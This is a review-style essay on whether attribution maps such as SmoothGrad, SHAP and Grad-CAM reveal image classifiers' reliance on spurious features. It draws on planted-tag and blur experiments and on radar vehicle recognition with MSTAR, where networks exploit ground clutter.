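| Measure | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known feature | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, unknown feature | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm (faulty network's map) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, false alarm (ideal map) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known feature | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
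| Blur, unknown feature | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm (faulty network's map) | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when a faulty network relied on it. But the maps of sound networks, which ignored the tag, also resembled the ideal map (similarity 0.46 to 0.61). The result was even worse for the dog photographs, where plain gradients produced maps closer to the ideal for sound networks (0.76) than for faulty ones (0.71). A highlighted tag in those maps therefore told a reviewer almost nothing about whether the network used it.

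The maps did not reliably reveal the blur. Even known-feature similarity, which assumes that the user knows about the blur, was only between 0.13 and 0.35 across the three datasets. A table in the paper's appendix, which uses different names for its measures, gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison on the hand X-rays. The two tables are hard to reconcile, which makes the size of the failure less certain.

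### The trial with 200 participants

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. About a quarter of the participants were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and another quarter were unfamiliar with the field. Only some participants were told about possible spurious features.

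Besides SmoothGrad maps, the trial included two other kinds of explanation. One ranks the training images that most affected a prediction. The other is a concept-based method called TCAV, for which someone collects example images of a concept, such as tags, and software measures how strongly a class score responds to that concept inside the network. The median recommendations were:

| Explanation | Sound network, not told | Sound network, told | Faulty network, not told | Faulty network, told |
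|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who saw concept-based explanations and knew about the possible features rejected the faulty network, giving it a median rating of 2. SmoothGrad lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, whether or not people knew about the possible features.

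That is a failure if the aim is to stop a faulty network from being used, but the maps had some effect. With SmoothGrad, both groups rated the faulty network one point below the sound one, whereas without explanations, the group told about the features rated it one point above. Adebayo and colleagues report that SmoothGrad's effect on ratings of the faulty network was statistically significant only for people who had not been told about the features.

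The husky trial was easier because its participants had all studied machine learning, snow is easy to recognise, and two of the ten predictions were errors that pointed to snow. The results of the two trials therefore don't contradict each other. The concept-based method is also limited when the feature is unknown, because somebody has to think of the concept first, and it struggled with the blur even when the concept was specified.

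### What an unknown-feature similarity of 0.37 means

Adebayo and colleagues infer from the unknown-feature measure that maps cannot conclusively reveal a fault when the user doesn't know the feature. This is a natural reading for guided backpropagation, because its value of 0.75 for the tag means that the maps of faulty and sound networks looked much alike, so a user would have had little to notice.

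This interpretation is much less convincing for the other three methods. Their values of 0.35 to 0.39 indicate weak similarity under the paper's rule of thumb. The maps of faulty and sound networks differed a lot, even on X-rays without a tag.

Retraining alone can change a map, so interpreting this difference requires knowing how much the maps of two sound networks differ. If the maps of two independently trained sound networks also had a similarity of 0.37, the planted tag would have added no noticeable difference, whereas if they had a similarity of 0.8, the tag would have changed the maps considerably. Adebayo and colleagues trained five networks for each condition, which is enough to compare ten pairs of sound networks, but they don't report this comparison. The figure of 0.37 therefore doesn't show whether the maps warn of the fault.

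A reviewer normally has one network and no sound version to compare it with, so even a clear difference between the two kinds of map might not help. The faulty network's map would have to look wrong by itself, and on an X-ray without a tag it might look like any other map of a hand. The paper's conclusion about users may well be right, but the human trial supports it better than the similarity scores do.

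### The reply of Explainer Divergence Scores

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replaced the similarity score with a test of whether a second program can be trained to determine from a map whether the network it explains is faulty.

They first showed that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. They made artificial maps like those a perfect method would produce, highlighting a planted stripe for faulty networks and the object for sound ones. The unknown-feature similarity was 0.991 for these maps and 0.996 for maps of pure noise, so a score on this measure is little evidence of a map's quality.

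Their own test has four steps:

1. Train 100 faulty and 100 sound networks for each planted feature, from different random starting weights.
2. Make maps for 70 networks of each kind, and label each map "faulty" or "sound".
3. Train a classifier to predict the label from the map.
4. Test it on maps from the remaining 30 networks of each kind, using new images.

The result is the classifier's accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. Because the test includes many networks of each kind, ordinary variation between training runs cannot by itself produce a high score. The earlier study did not include this comparison.

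Cardozo and colleagues used integrated gradients on two sets of computer-generated images, dSprites (simple flat shapes) and 3dshapes (coloured solid objects). The planted features were a small square in a corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. The hardest images for the classifier should be those that lack the feature and belong to a class unconnected with it:

| Planted feature | dSprites, all images | dSprites, hardest images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, hardest images |
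|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 80% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83% | 69% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 72% | 61% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

So the maps can contain a lot of information about a fault, even when the feature is absent from the image. But Cardozo and colleagues say people often cannot see this information. In the 3dshapes maps for the hardest images, they found no obvious sign that a person could use.

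This result answers the claim that the maps contain no warning, but it doesn't give the reviewer a warning they can use. The classifier learned from 140 networks already known to be sound or faulty, and anyone who can train 70 sound networks for a task can deploy one of them instead. All the faulty networks had the same planted feature, so the results don't show whether a classifier trained on maps of networks that rely on a square would recognise a network that relies on a stripe. The classifier may also have learned a general difference between the maps, such as how grainy they are, that doesn't help locate the spurious feature.

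In the human trial, only concept-based explanations led people to reject a faulty network. Yet in Cardozo and colleagues' tests, a concept-based method scored only 57 to 74%, below the maps in five of six cases. The two studies used different concept methods, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a small amount of clearly labelled information is more useful to a person than a lot of information spread over thousands of pixels.

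### Bright features attract high scores

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) compared networks for which the relative importance of features was known, and found that some methods were more likely than others to give unimportant features high scores. This is similar to the later finding that sound networks' maps highlighted a hospital tag.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 pictures of each, under three conditions. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark. In the second, half the pictures of each animal had it, so it did not predict the animal. In the third, no training picture had it. The researchers made maps for the same test pictures with and without the watermark, using deconvolution, integrated gradients, GradientSHAP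 and two versions of LRP.

The first group of networks used the watermark. Their performance, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the animal. But the maps barely showed this reliance on the watermark. In all three conditions, the watermarked area got roughly twice the image's average score when the watermark was present, and about the average score when it was absent. The watermark's presence explained 45 to 67% of the variation in the area's score, while whether it had been a useful clue in training or an equally common distraction explained only 2 or 3%.

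Clark and colleagues then reversed the coding of the images, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. The pictures and the networks' accuracy stayed essentially the same, but with GradientSHAP and one version of LRP, the watermark now lowered the area's score. The result was mostly the same with integrated gradients. This is expected of methods that multiply by the pixel's value or by its distance from a baseline of zero, as with the dark shadow in a radar image.

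This casts doubt on the usual account of the horse pictures, that LRP highlighted the source tag because the classifier relied on it. LRP might have highlighted a bright tag anyway. The evidence that the classifier relied on the tag comes from cutting it out and pasting it onto the Ferrari picture. The neural network's map highlighted the horse and rider instead, which counts in favour of the maps, but the two classifiers were too different in kind for a clean comparison.

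There are reasons not to judge the maps too harshly on the watermark result. The networks relied on the watermark only partly, and still scored 0.86 on pictures without it. The networks in the second condition may also have had to respond to the watermark to recognize the animal underneath, so a faithful map could highlight it in both conditions. Clark and colleagues also dropped the signs of the attribution scores, which might have distinguished the two conditions.

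These excuses apply less to a second experiment, in which Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. In one condition, dark pictures tended to show animals and light ones vehicles. Networks trained this way relied heavily on lightness, falling from 0.97 to 0.64 when it stopped being a clue. Yet for every method except deconvolution, the share of the score attributed to lightness depended mainly on how light the test picture was, whatever the training condition.

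If the same tendency holds for radar, maps will favour the bright vehicle even when the network relies heavily on the ground.

### Forcing a network to use the feature

In many of these experiments, it isn't certain what the correct map should look like. A high spurious score proves that adding a tag is enough to change the network's answer, but not that the network ignores the hand in a tagged X-ray of the right age group. The hand and the tag may both contribute, in which case a faithful map would highlight both and receive a lower score for doing so.

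Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, examined an earlier experiment with dogs and birds in which the background perfectly predicted the animal. The experiment's designers had assumed that a correct map should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it was accurate with the animal alone, with the background alone and with both, so a map that highlighted the animal could also be correct. MSTAR may be similar, since both the vehicle and the clutter reveal the class.

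Their solution was to make the original labels useless. Each picture keeps its label with probability r and otherwise gets the opposite one. A network that ignores the planted feature can then expect an accuracy of at most

max(r, 1 − r)

With r = 0.5 this is 50%. Zhou and colleagues relabelled photographs of similar bird species in this way, then altered the pictures that had one of the two new labels by blurring them, brightening them, shifting their colours, adding noise or adding a watermark. Any network with 95% accuracy must be using the alteration, because nothing else in the picture predicts the label.

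Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, 70 of which exceeded 95% accuracy. For these 70, a correct map should place nearly all of its score within the area that the alteration could affect. The team tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, and none consistently came close to that. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its score in areas that covered 40% of the picture. Scores scattered at random would have put 40% there.

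The area used to judge a map has to include every place where the feature could have been. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom, a network can recognise the second class by the empty space at the top. A map that highlights that space is then correct, even though it looks wrong.

### Traffic signs in typical and random surroundings

In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) studied a link between traffic signs and their backgrounds, which is milder and more realistic than the extreme cases of planted tags and relabelled birds. They generated six sets of images of German traffic signs, with 82 kinds of sign and 41,000 training images per set. In three sets, signs appeared in their typical surroundings, such as a wild animal warning in the countryside or a warning about children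 in a town. In the other three, the surroundings were random. Each group of three had one set with a fixed frontal view, one with moderate changes of camera angle and one with large changes.

Sielemann and colleagues trained three network designs on each set and measured the share of the map's score that fell on the sign, using 16,400 test images with typical surroundings. A network that relies more on the surroundings should have a lower share. The results after training on frontal views were:

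| Network | KernelSHAP, random surroundings | KernelSHAP, typical surroundings | Grad-CAM, random surroundings | Grad-CAM, typical surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | 65.9% | 63.3% | 54.7% | 58.7% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 63.7% | 61.9% | 81.5% | 68.7% |
| ResNet50 | 74.2% | 73.1% | 91.9% | 90.4% |

Across all camera settings, the share moved in the expected direction in eight of nine comparisons with KernelSHAP and seven of nine with Grad-CAM. The KernelSHAP shifts were small, between 0.5 and 2.6 percentage points. For ConvNeXt-Small on frontal views, the two methods showed shifts in opposite directions.

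Small shifts in the maps may be correct. All the networks were more than 99% accurate, and those trained on typical surroundings lost at most about 0.1 percentage points of accuracy when the surroundings became random. They relied very little on the background, so a faithful map shouldn't change much.

Differences between network designs cause more trouble for a reviewer. With KernelSHAP, a ResNet50 trained on typical surroundings put 73.1% of the score on the sign, while a ConvNeXt-Small trained on random surroundings put 65.9% there. A rule rejecting any network with less than 70% on the target would have accepted the ResNet50, which had a background clue to learn, and rejected the ConvNeXt-Small, which had none.

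The task also mattered more than the background link. When Sielemann and colleagues trained networks only on signs of one shape, the share of attribution on the sign rose by 3 to 8 percentage points. They suggest that a network needs the area just outside the sign to determine whether it is round or triangular. Because this is a sensible use of the background, they warn against treating reliance on the background as evidence of a faulty network. A radar network might likewise use the ground beside a vehicle to find the edge of its shadow.

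The maps came from one training run of each network. The paper's narrow error margins describe variation between images, so some of the smaller shifts might still disappear after retraining. As with the X-rays, several training runs of each condition would show whether they do.

### Why clutter texture is closer to the blur than to the tag

The experiments suggest that maps work best for a feature that is small, has sharp edges and appears in only some of the images. Clutter texture has none of these properties:

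| | Hospital tag | Background blur | Clutter texture in MSTAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | One small area | The whole background | Everything outside the target and shadow |
| Outline of its own | Yes | No | No |
| Images without it | All other classes | All other classes | None |
| What a person sees | A label | A slightly soft background | Grass that looks much the same around every vehicle |

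A blur doesn't put a new object in the picture. It changes how neighbouring pixels relate to each other, and so does a change in the texture of grass. Take two rows of clutter pixels:

- 4, 6, 4, 6, 4, 6, 4, 6
- 4, 4, 6, 6, 4, 4, 6, 6

The two rows contain the same values and have the same mean. Suppose a network tells them apart by adding up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which gives 28 for the first row and 12 for the second. The evidence is spread across the row, so replacing the third pixel of the first row with the mean of 5 only lowers the sum from 28 to 22. In a real crop with thousands of clutter pixels, the effect of replacing any one of them would be tiny.

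Adding up the scores over the region doesn't always help. The gradients for the first row are −4, 8, −8, 8, −8, 8, −8 and 4, which add up to zero. This total correctly indicates that brightening all the grass would not change the class score. But a reviewer could wrongly conclude from it that the network ignores the grass, when the network in this example uses nothing else. Adding the absolute values of the gradients avoids the cancellation but also counts noise.

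The last column of the table also shows one reason MSTAR is harder than the blur experiment. Adebayo and colleagues could compare images with and without the blur, but every MSTAR image has clutter that may reveal its class. The reviewer has no clean images for comparison and would have to make some, for example by swapping the clutter between classes.

Some evidence suggests that maps can reveal reliance on diffuse features. Cardozo and colleagues' classifier recognised networks that relied on noise over the whole image with 98.7% accuracy on 3dshapes. Reliance on clutter texture may therefore leave traces in a radar network's maps. Testing whether these traces are strong enough to use would require training several radar networks with the original clutter and several with exchanged clutter, then comparing their maps. Running those networks on altered images, as Shaya does by blanking out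 a square around the vehicle, would reveal their reliance on the clutter more directly.

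## Tests that remove parts of radar images

The most direct way to test whether a radar network uses ground clutter is to remove the vehicle, its shadow or the clutter from the image and measure the remaining accuracy. Researchers can train a new network on images that show only clutter, to learn whether clutter alone identifies the vehicle. They can also train a network on whole images and hide regions only during testing, to measure how much accuracy it loses without them. The two tests give very different results and are easy to confuse.

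### Recognising vehicles from the ground alone

Schumacher and Schiller found in 2005, according to Shaya, that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by exploiting clutter that was identical in the training and test images. They warned against extrapolating those scores to real conditions. Neural networks had the same problem. Zhou, Wang and colleagues pointed out in *SAR ATR of Ground Vehicles Based on LM-BN-CNN* (2018) that most networks used only the centre of each image, which removed much but not all of the clutter. Shaya reports that when the same team trained a network on clutter alone, it was more than 40% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing.

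Shaya repeated the test with ConvNeXt-Small, a modern network pretrained on photographs, and with a small network trained from scratch. A black square covered the vehicle in both the training and test images. The square was the same size in every image, so it could not reveal the size of the vehicle.

| Side of the black square | Width of the remaining frame | ConvNeXt-Small | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|
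| No square | Whole image | 99.1% | 80.6% |
| 48 pixels | 40 pixels | – | 75.6% |
| 64 pixels | 32 pixels | 74.9% | 68.4% |
| 80 pixels | 24 pixels | – | 64.0% |
| 96 pixels | 16 pixels | 73.3% | 61.8% |
| 112 pixels | 8 pixels | – | 39.9% |

ConvNeXt-Small lost less than two points when the square grew from 64 to 96 pixels, so the information must reach well away from the vehicle, even though the end of a long shadow may have extended beyond the smaller squares.

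These results show that MSTAR's clutter is enough to identify most of the vehicles. They do not depend on an attribution method or a baseline, and the networks were trained on images with the same black square, so it was not a new kind of input at test time. A network trained on whole images might still not use the clutter, because the vehicle is enough too. When Shaya blacked out everything except the central 64-pixel square, ConvNeXt-Small scored 98.5%, although that square also contains some shadow and grass.

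### Hiding regions from a trained network

Belloni and colleagues tested a network that had learned from whole images. They adapted AlexNet, an older network for photographs, to MSTAR, and it reached 98% on the ten classes. They then used the SARBake outlines to paint the target, the shadow or the clutter black in every test image, in every combination. The table gives the overall accuracy and the results for seven of the classes:

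| Visible regions | All ten | 2S1 | T72 | BTR70 | BRDM2 | ZIL131 | D7 | ZSU-23/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 98% | 97% | 97% | 100% | 99% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Target and clutter | 65% | 97% | 94% | 98% | 13% | 74% | 15% | 72% |
| Target and shadow | 33% | 4% | 17% | 5% | 9% | 34% | 87% | 99% |
| Shadow and clutter | 27% | 5% | 0% | 29% | 88% | 97% | 0% | 4% |
| Target | 34% | 3% | 16% | 6% | 3% | 36% | 88% | 99% |
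| Clutter | 23% | 8% | 0% | 70% | 37% | 97% | 0% | 4% |
| Shadow | 16% | 1% | 0% | 2% | 3% | 48% | 80% | 4% |

Hiding the clutter lowered accuracy nearly as much as hiding the target. The network recognised the 2S1 gun 97% of the time from the target and clutter together, but only 3% of the time from the target alone. The ZSU-23/4 was the exception, since the network could recognise it from the target alone.

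Belloni and colleagues give three reasons for caution, one of which is that the network may default to the label "ZIL131" when it is uncertain. A network that labelled every clutter-only image "ZIL131" would be right for every ZIL131 and wrong for every other target, for an overall accuracy of about 10%. This default could therefore explain the 97% accuracy for the ZIL131, but not the 70% for the BTR70.

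The same doubt applies to the D7 bulldozer, which Belloni and colleagues list among the vehicles that the network recognises partly by their shadows. A shadow-only image is almost blank, because it shows a dark patch on a black background. The D7's 80% may only mean that the network usually labels blank images "D7". Counting how often it also labels other vehicles' shadows "D7" would settle this.

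Some of what the masks treat as clutter may also belong to the target. A radar pulse can bounce between the vehicle and the ground before it returns, an effect called multipath, and these echoes can land outside the vehicle's outline and carry information about its height. Multipath is less likely to explain Shaya's result, because the 16-pixel frame lies far from the vehicle and gave almost the same accuracy as a wider one.

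Black masks also make images unnatural. Belloni and colleagues suspect that hiding the shadow does relatively little harm because the shadow is already dark. By the same reasoning, hiding the clutter should do a lot of harm, because it turns most of the image black. Liu and colleagues add that real obstructions in radar images don't look like patches of zeros. The 34% for the target alone is therefore a poor guide to how much information the target contains. Shaya reports that Heiligers and Huizing, who trained on cut-out targets in 2018, reached 97.2% with the target alone and 77.0% with the shadow alone.

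In a gentler test, Belloni and colleagues covered part of each image with a black square of 11 by 11 pixels. They first rotated and centred the vehicles so that all of them faced the same way, then made an occlusion map for each class by measuring accuracy over all its test images with the square in different positions. For most of the tanks and armoured carriers with a prominent turret, covering the turret reduced accuracy the most. For the BRDM2 and the BTR70, covering the vehicle reduced accuracy less than covering its surroundings. No position mattered much for the ZIL131, which could mean that the network chooses this class by default or that several parts of the image provide overlapping evidence for it.

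The training procedure changed these results. A second AlexNet, trained without randomly shifted copies of the images, scored 95% and appeared to depend more on the surroundings for the 2S1, BRDM2, BTR70 and ZIL131.

### Region scores for eight networks

Li and colleagues wanted a single number for the influence of clutter, so they calculated the Shapley values of the target, shadow and clutter from the class score. They replaced absent regions with weak random noise, because a black baseline would look like shadow. They then divided each region's value by the sum of the absolute values, averaged over five runs:

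| Network | Weights, in millions | Clutter | Target | Shadow | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 0.3 | 35.9% | 44.5% | 19.6% | 95.7% |
| AM-CNN | 2.6 | 27.1% | 53.2% | 19.7% | 97.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.0 | 31.0% | 40.8% | 28.2% | 92.8% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 6.5 | 33.3% | 38.2% | 28.6% | 93.1% |
| MVGGNet | 16.8 | 34.2% | 33.0% | 32.8% | 95.8% |
| ResNet34 | 21.3 | 39.4% | 34.5% | 26.1% | 95.8% |
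| ResNet50 | 23.5 | 37.8% | 36.5% | 25.7% | 98.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 27.8 | 49.7% | 27.4% | 23.0% | 98.2% |

Clutter received more credit than the target in the four largest networks, and half of the total credit in the most accurate network. Its share was smallest in AM-CNN, which was only one point less accurate than the best network. Test accuracy is evidently a poor indicator of how much a network depends on clutter.

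The shares also changed during training. In A-ConvNet, clutter's share rose at first, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the network began by concentrating on differences in the background. In the trained A-ConvNet, the target had a negative value for the four classes with the lowest signal-to-clutter ratio, meaning that replacing the vehicle with noise raised the network's confidence in the correct class on average.

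Li and colleagues also measured whether two regions are worth more together than apart. For regions i and j, they averaged

v(i and j) − v(i) − v(j) + v(neither)

over the cases with and without the third region, where v is the class score. A negative result means that the two regions supply overlapping evidence. The results were positive for every pair in every network. In A-ConvNet, target and clutter had an interaction of 4.48, compared with 1.57 for target and shadow. This is what one would expect of a network that compares the brightness of the vehicle with that of the ground. However, a network that fails whenever any region looks strange would also produce positive interactions, so some of the effect may come from the noise.

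Like other attributions, region Shapley values depend on the baseline. Li and colleagues report that a blank image filled with either black or noise doesn't score zero for every class. They used shares to make the networks comparable, but this doesn't remove the baseline's effect.

Belloni and colleagues' accuracies allow a rough check with black instead of noise as the baseline. If accuracy replaces the class score, and an entirely black image is assumed to give the 10% accuracy expected from guessing, the Shapley formula assigns 41.5 percentage points of accuracy to the target, 33 to the clutter and 13.5 to the shadow. Clutter gets 37.5% of the total, which is in the middle of Li and colleagues' range. Black and noise therefore lead to similar estimates, though both make unnatural images.

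### Evening out the signal-to-clutter ratio

To find out what the networks use in the clutter, Li and colleagues changed its brightness. They drew a new signal-to-clutter ratio for each image at random between 11 and 14 decibels, whatever the class, and multiplied every clutter pixel by

α = 10^((old ratio − new ratio)/20)

For example, if the target's mean brightness is 100 and the clutter's is 40, the ratio is about 8 decibels. If the new ratio is 12 decibels, α is 0.63, and multiplying the clutter by α lowers its mean to about 25. Every class has the same range of new ratios, so a network can no longer use the ratio to identify the class.

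Clutter's share fell, which confirms that the signal-to-clutter ratio was part of the background correlation, but it was still substantial in the larger networks. Multiplying all the clutter by the same number leaves its texture intact. For example, if two neighbouring pixels with values of 30 and 50 are scaled to 19 and 31.5, the second is still about 1.7 times as bright as the first. Li and colleagues suggest that a network with more weights has more capacity to memorise such patterns.

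Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, however. The largest networks were first trained on photographs, and they also differed from the small ones in design. The training on photographs may not have caused the reliance on clutter, since ConvNeXt-Tiny relied more on clutter without it, and its test accuracy was only 55%. Li and colleagues name the training method and the network's structure as other possible influences. The safer conclusion is that correcting the brightness of the clutter is not enough to stop a network from using it.

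### Moving vehicles onto other ground

Researchers can test a network trained on whole images without leaving a black hole in the test image by pasting a vehicle onto clutter from an image of another class. If the network does not rely on the clutter, its accuracy should hardly change. Shaya reports that Geng and colleagues (2023) saw accuracy fall to between 50% and 60% after the swap.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Contrastive Learning Model Based Background Debiasing in SAR ATR*, used the swap to train a network and to test it. They started from SimCLR, a contrastive method that makes two altered copies of each image and trains the network to give the copies similar internal descriptions and different images different ones. The two copies show the same ground, so the network can easily succeed by matching the ground.

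Their method adds two training branches that make this strategy fail. The network must give a vehicle similar descriptions before and after it is moved onto ground from another class, and give different vehicles on the same ground different descriptions. A simple classifier then learns to identify the vehicles from these descriptions.

| | SimCLR | Dual contrastive method |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary test images | 96.2% | 96.2% |
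| Accuracy on swapped backgrounds | 54.4% | 94.4% |
| Shapley value of the target | 0.321 | 0.593 |
| Shapley value of the background | 0.175 | 0.113 |
| Background's share | 35.3% | 16.0% |

The two networks perform indistinguishably on the ordinary test but differ by 40 points after the swap. This is stronger evidence that networks trained in the usual way use the background than a clutter-only test provides. However, one study of attribution maps concluded that the background plays no role in MSTAR.

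SimCLR's fall may partly reflect the design of the test. Zhang and colleagues divided each image into two regions with a program that detects bright targets, so a vehicle's shadow probably counted as background. Some vehicles may therefore have lost their shadows in the swap, which would also have hurt a network that used shadows sensibly. The dual contrastive method also had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of composite image. All the replacement backgrounds came from MSTAR, so the 94.4% doesn't measure how the network would perform in a town or a forest.

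The Shapley values change in the same direction as the swap results, but the shares exaggerate the change. The background's value fell by about a third. If the target's value had stayed at 0.321, the background's share would have fallen only to 26%. The rest of the drop, to 16%, comes from the target's higher value. A reviewer who sees only the percentages can't tell whether a network uses the ground less or the vehicle more.

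The shares also aren't proportional to the losses of accuracy. The background received about a third of the credit in SimCLR, which lost 42 points in the swap, and about a sixth in the dual contrastive method, which lost 2. Most of the second network's loss came from a few classes, above all the BRDM2, where accuracy fell from 97% to 83%. The BRDM2 is also one of the two vehicles for which covering the surroundings reduced the accuracy of Belloni and colleagues' network more than covering the vehicle did.

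Earlier attempts to remove the reliance on clutter had similar success when measured by Shapley values. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* reduced clutter's share of the credit in six networks from 24–44% to 5–9%. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* found that cropping the images more tightly reduced clutter's share but didn't solve the problem. It also tested two existing methods designed to cope with changed conditions, and clutter still received 26% and 34% of the credit.

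### Datasets with more than one background

Collecting the training and test images in different places is a better remedy, but expensive. Belloni and colleagues did it on a small scale with their Military Ground Target Dataset, which contains laboratory radar images of three model vehicles about 1.5 m long. The laboratory backgrounds and turret positions differ between training and testing. Their AlexNet scored 92% on the dataset with additional altered training images and 79% without them. The dataset can't replace MSTAR because it has only three vehicles, mostly made of plastic.

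ATRNet-STAR is a more serious candidate. To build it, Liu and colleagues flew a drone-mounted radar over 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory, a wood, an area of sandstone and an area of bare soil. They used four depression angles and placed the vehicles off-centre in the image crops. They note that MSTAR, by comparison, was collected on three grasslands, and that most of its public images come from one of them.

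More scenes did not remove the background correlation. Shaya blacked out an 80-pixel square around each vehicle and trained ConvNeXt-Small on the rest of the image. The network identified the vehicle in 63.3% of the test images, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Because the vehicles are off-centre, the position of the black square could have been a clue, but a network that received only the position scored 5.2%.

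The benchmark's split between training and test images probably explains much of this. Its standard test set is a random 30% of the images from all the scenes. Liu and colleagues say that time and cost kept them from moving the vehicles often, so a car could stand on the same patch of ground in both the training and test images.

A harder test in the same benchmark trains networks on sandstone and bare soil and tests them in the city, factory and wood. Shaya's results show the background turning from a help into a hindrance:

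| Input in training and testing | New images from the training scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Square around the vehicle | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Everything outside the square | 75.6% | 6.9% |

Removing the background raised accuracy in the new scenes by 8 points, which is direct evidence that the network trained on whole images was using the ground. But even without the background, accuracy fell from 94.7% to 30.8%, so the background outside the square accounts for only a small part of the failure. Buildings and trees also change how the vehicle itself looks. Liu and colleagues describe shadows from tall objects that hide parts of a vehicle, and echoes from nearby trees that overlap it. The 80-pixel square also leaves some ground visible, since the typical vehicle's bounding box is only 45 pixels wide.

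In Liu and colleagues' own tests on ordinary radar images, networks scored between 12.9 and 33.6% in the new scenes. The network from *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition*, which learns to separate the vehicle from the clutter, did best. It scored 27.6% in the wood, where no other network tested on such images exceeded 7%. On the random split it scored 89.1%, below ConvNeXt's 96.0%, but ConvNeXt scored only 16.5% in the new scenes.

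Training on more radar data doesn't seem to fix the problem either. SARATR-X is a network that learned from about 180,000 unlabelled radar images before being trained for a specific task. Shaya found that it was about as accurate as ConvNeXt-Small on whole images, but 5.9 points more accurate on MSTAR and 4.2 points more accurate on ATRNet-STAR when the vehicle was blacked out. Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies more on the background. However, both networks were trained on images without the vehicle for these tests, so the results show only that SARATR-X can extract more information from clutter. The test with a change of scene is a fairer comparison. Removing the background in that test raised accuracy by 9.3 points for SARATR-X and 8 points for ConvNeXt-Small, so the background misled them to a similar degree.

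## Attribution maps of radar target classifiers

Panati, Wagner and Brüggenwirth (2022), at a Fraunhofer radar institute, applied Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP to an MSTAR network. They conclude in their abstract that the network classifies only by target information and that clutter "plays no role". However, ordinary networks lose around 40 points of accuracy when MSTAR vehicles are moved onto other ground.

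They contrast this with past studies, which they say showed that networks recognised MSTAR targets solely by clutter. The tests on clutter support only the weaker claim that many networks use clutter alongside the vehicle, so evidence that a network uses the vehicle doesn't show that it ignores clutter.

Grad-CAM has also led to the opposite conclusion on the same dataset. Shaya reports that Heiligers and Huizing applied it in 2018 to a network with 97.6% accuracy and found that the network relied on clutter for six of the ten classes.

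### Possible explanations, and a test to decide between them

Panati and colleagues' network may really not have relied on the ground, since reliance on clutter varies with a network's design and training and with how tightly the images are cropped. But clutter received at least 27% of the credit in all eight networks that Li and colleagues scored by region, so a network with no reliance on it would be unusual.

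Coarse maps could have hidden the network's reliance on pixels outside the vehicle. A Grad-CAM cell or LIME superpixel can cover both the edge of a vehicle and the background next to it, and a reader who expects the network to use the vehicle will dismiss the highlighted background as blur.

The choice of images matters if a network uses clutter only for some classes. Heiligers and Huizing's network did not rely on clutter for four of its ten classes. One example from a randomly chosen class would therefore have a 40% chance of looking clean, but three examples from different randomly chosen classes would all look clean only about 3% of the time. This explanation works only if there were very few examples or the selection favoured clean maps.

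The maps may also be unfaithful, for example by overweighting bright objects relative to diffuse texture. If three methods all overweight the bright vehicle, their agreement is weak evidence that the maps are faithful. SHAP scores also depend on the baseline, which *Exploring the Explainability of SAR Target Classification Using Shap Method* examines for radar.

A background swap on the network that produced the maps would settle most of this:

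1. Keep the trained weights as they are.
2. Move each test vehicle, with its shadow, onto ground from another image of the same class. Any loss of accuracy comes from cutting and pasting.
3. Move each vehicle and its shadow onto ground from other classes. Any further loss comes from class information in the ground.
4. Add up the map scores for target, shadow and clutter over the whole test set.

Suppose accuracy is 96% after the same-class swap. If it is also about 96% after the other swap, Panati and colleagues are right about their network. If it falls to 60%, the network relies on clutter. A large total for clutter in step 4 would then mean that the maps contained the evidence but the reader missed it, because of the display or the choice of images. A small total would mean that the maps were unfaithful.

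### Nine methods on six networks

Bauer and colleagues made a much broader comparison, with networks that had less opportunity to use the ground as a cue. They trained six networks on simulated radar images from SAMPLE, a dataset that pairs simulated and measured images of ten kinds of military ground vehicle. The networks scored between 87% and 94% on the measured images.

A network can't do well on this test by memorising the patch of grass where a truck stood, unless the simulation reproduced that patch. This makes maps that highlight the target more believable here than on MSTAR, but it also means they can't settle the argument about MSTAR.

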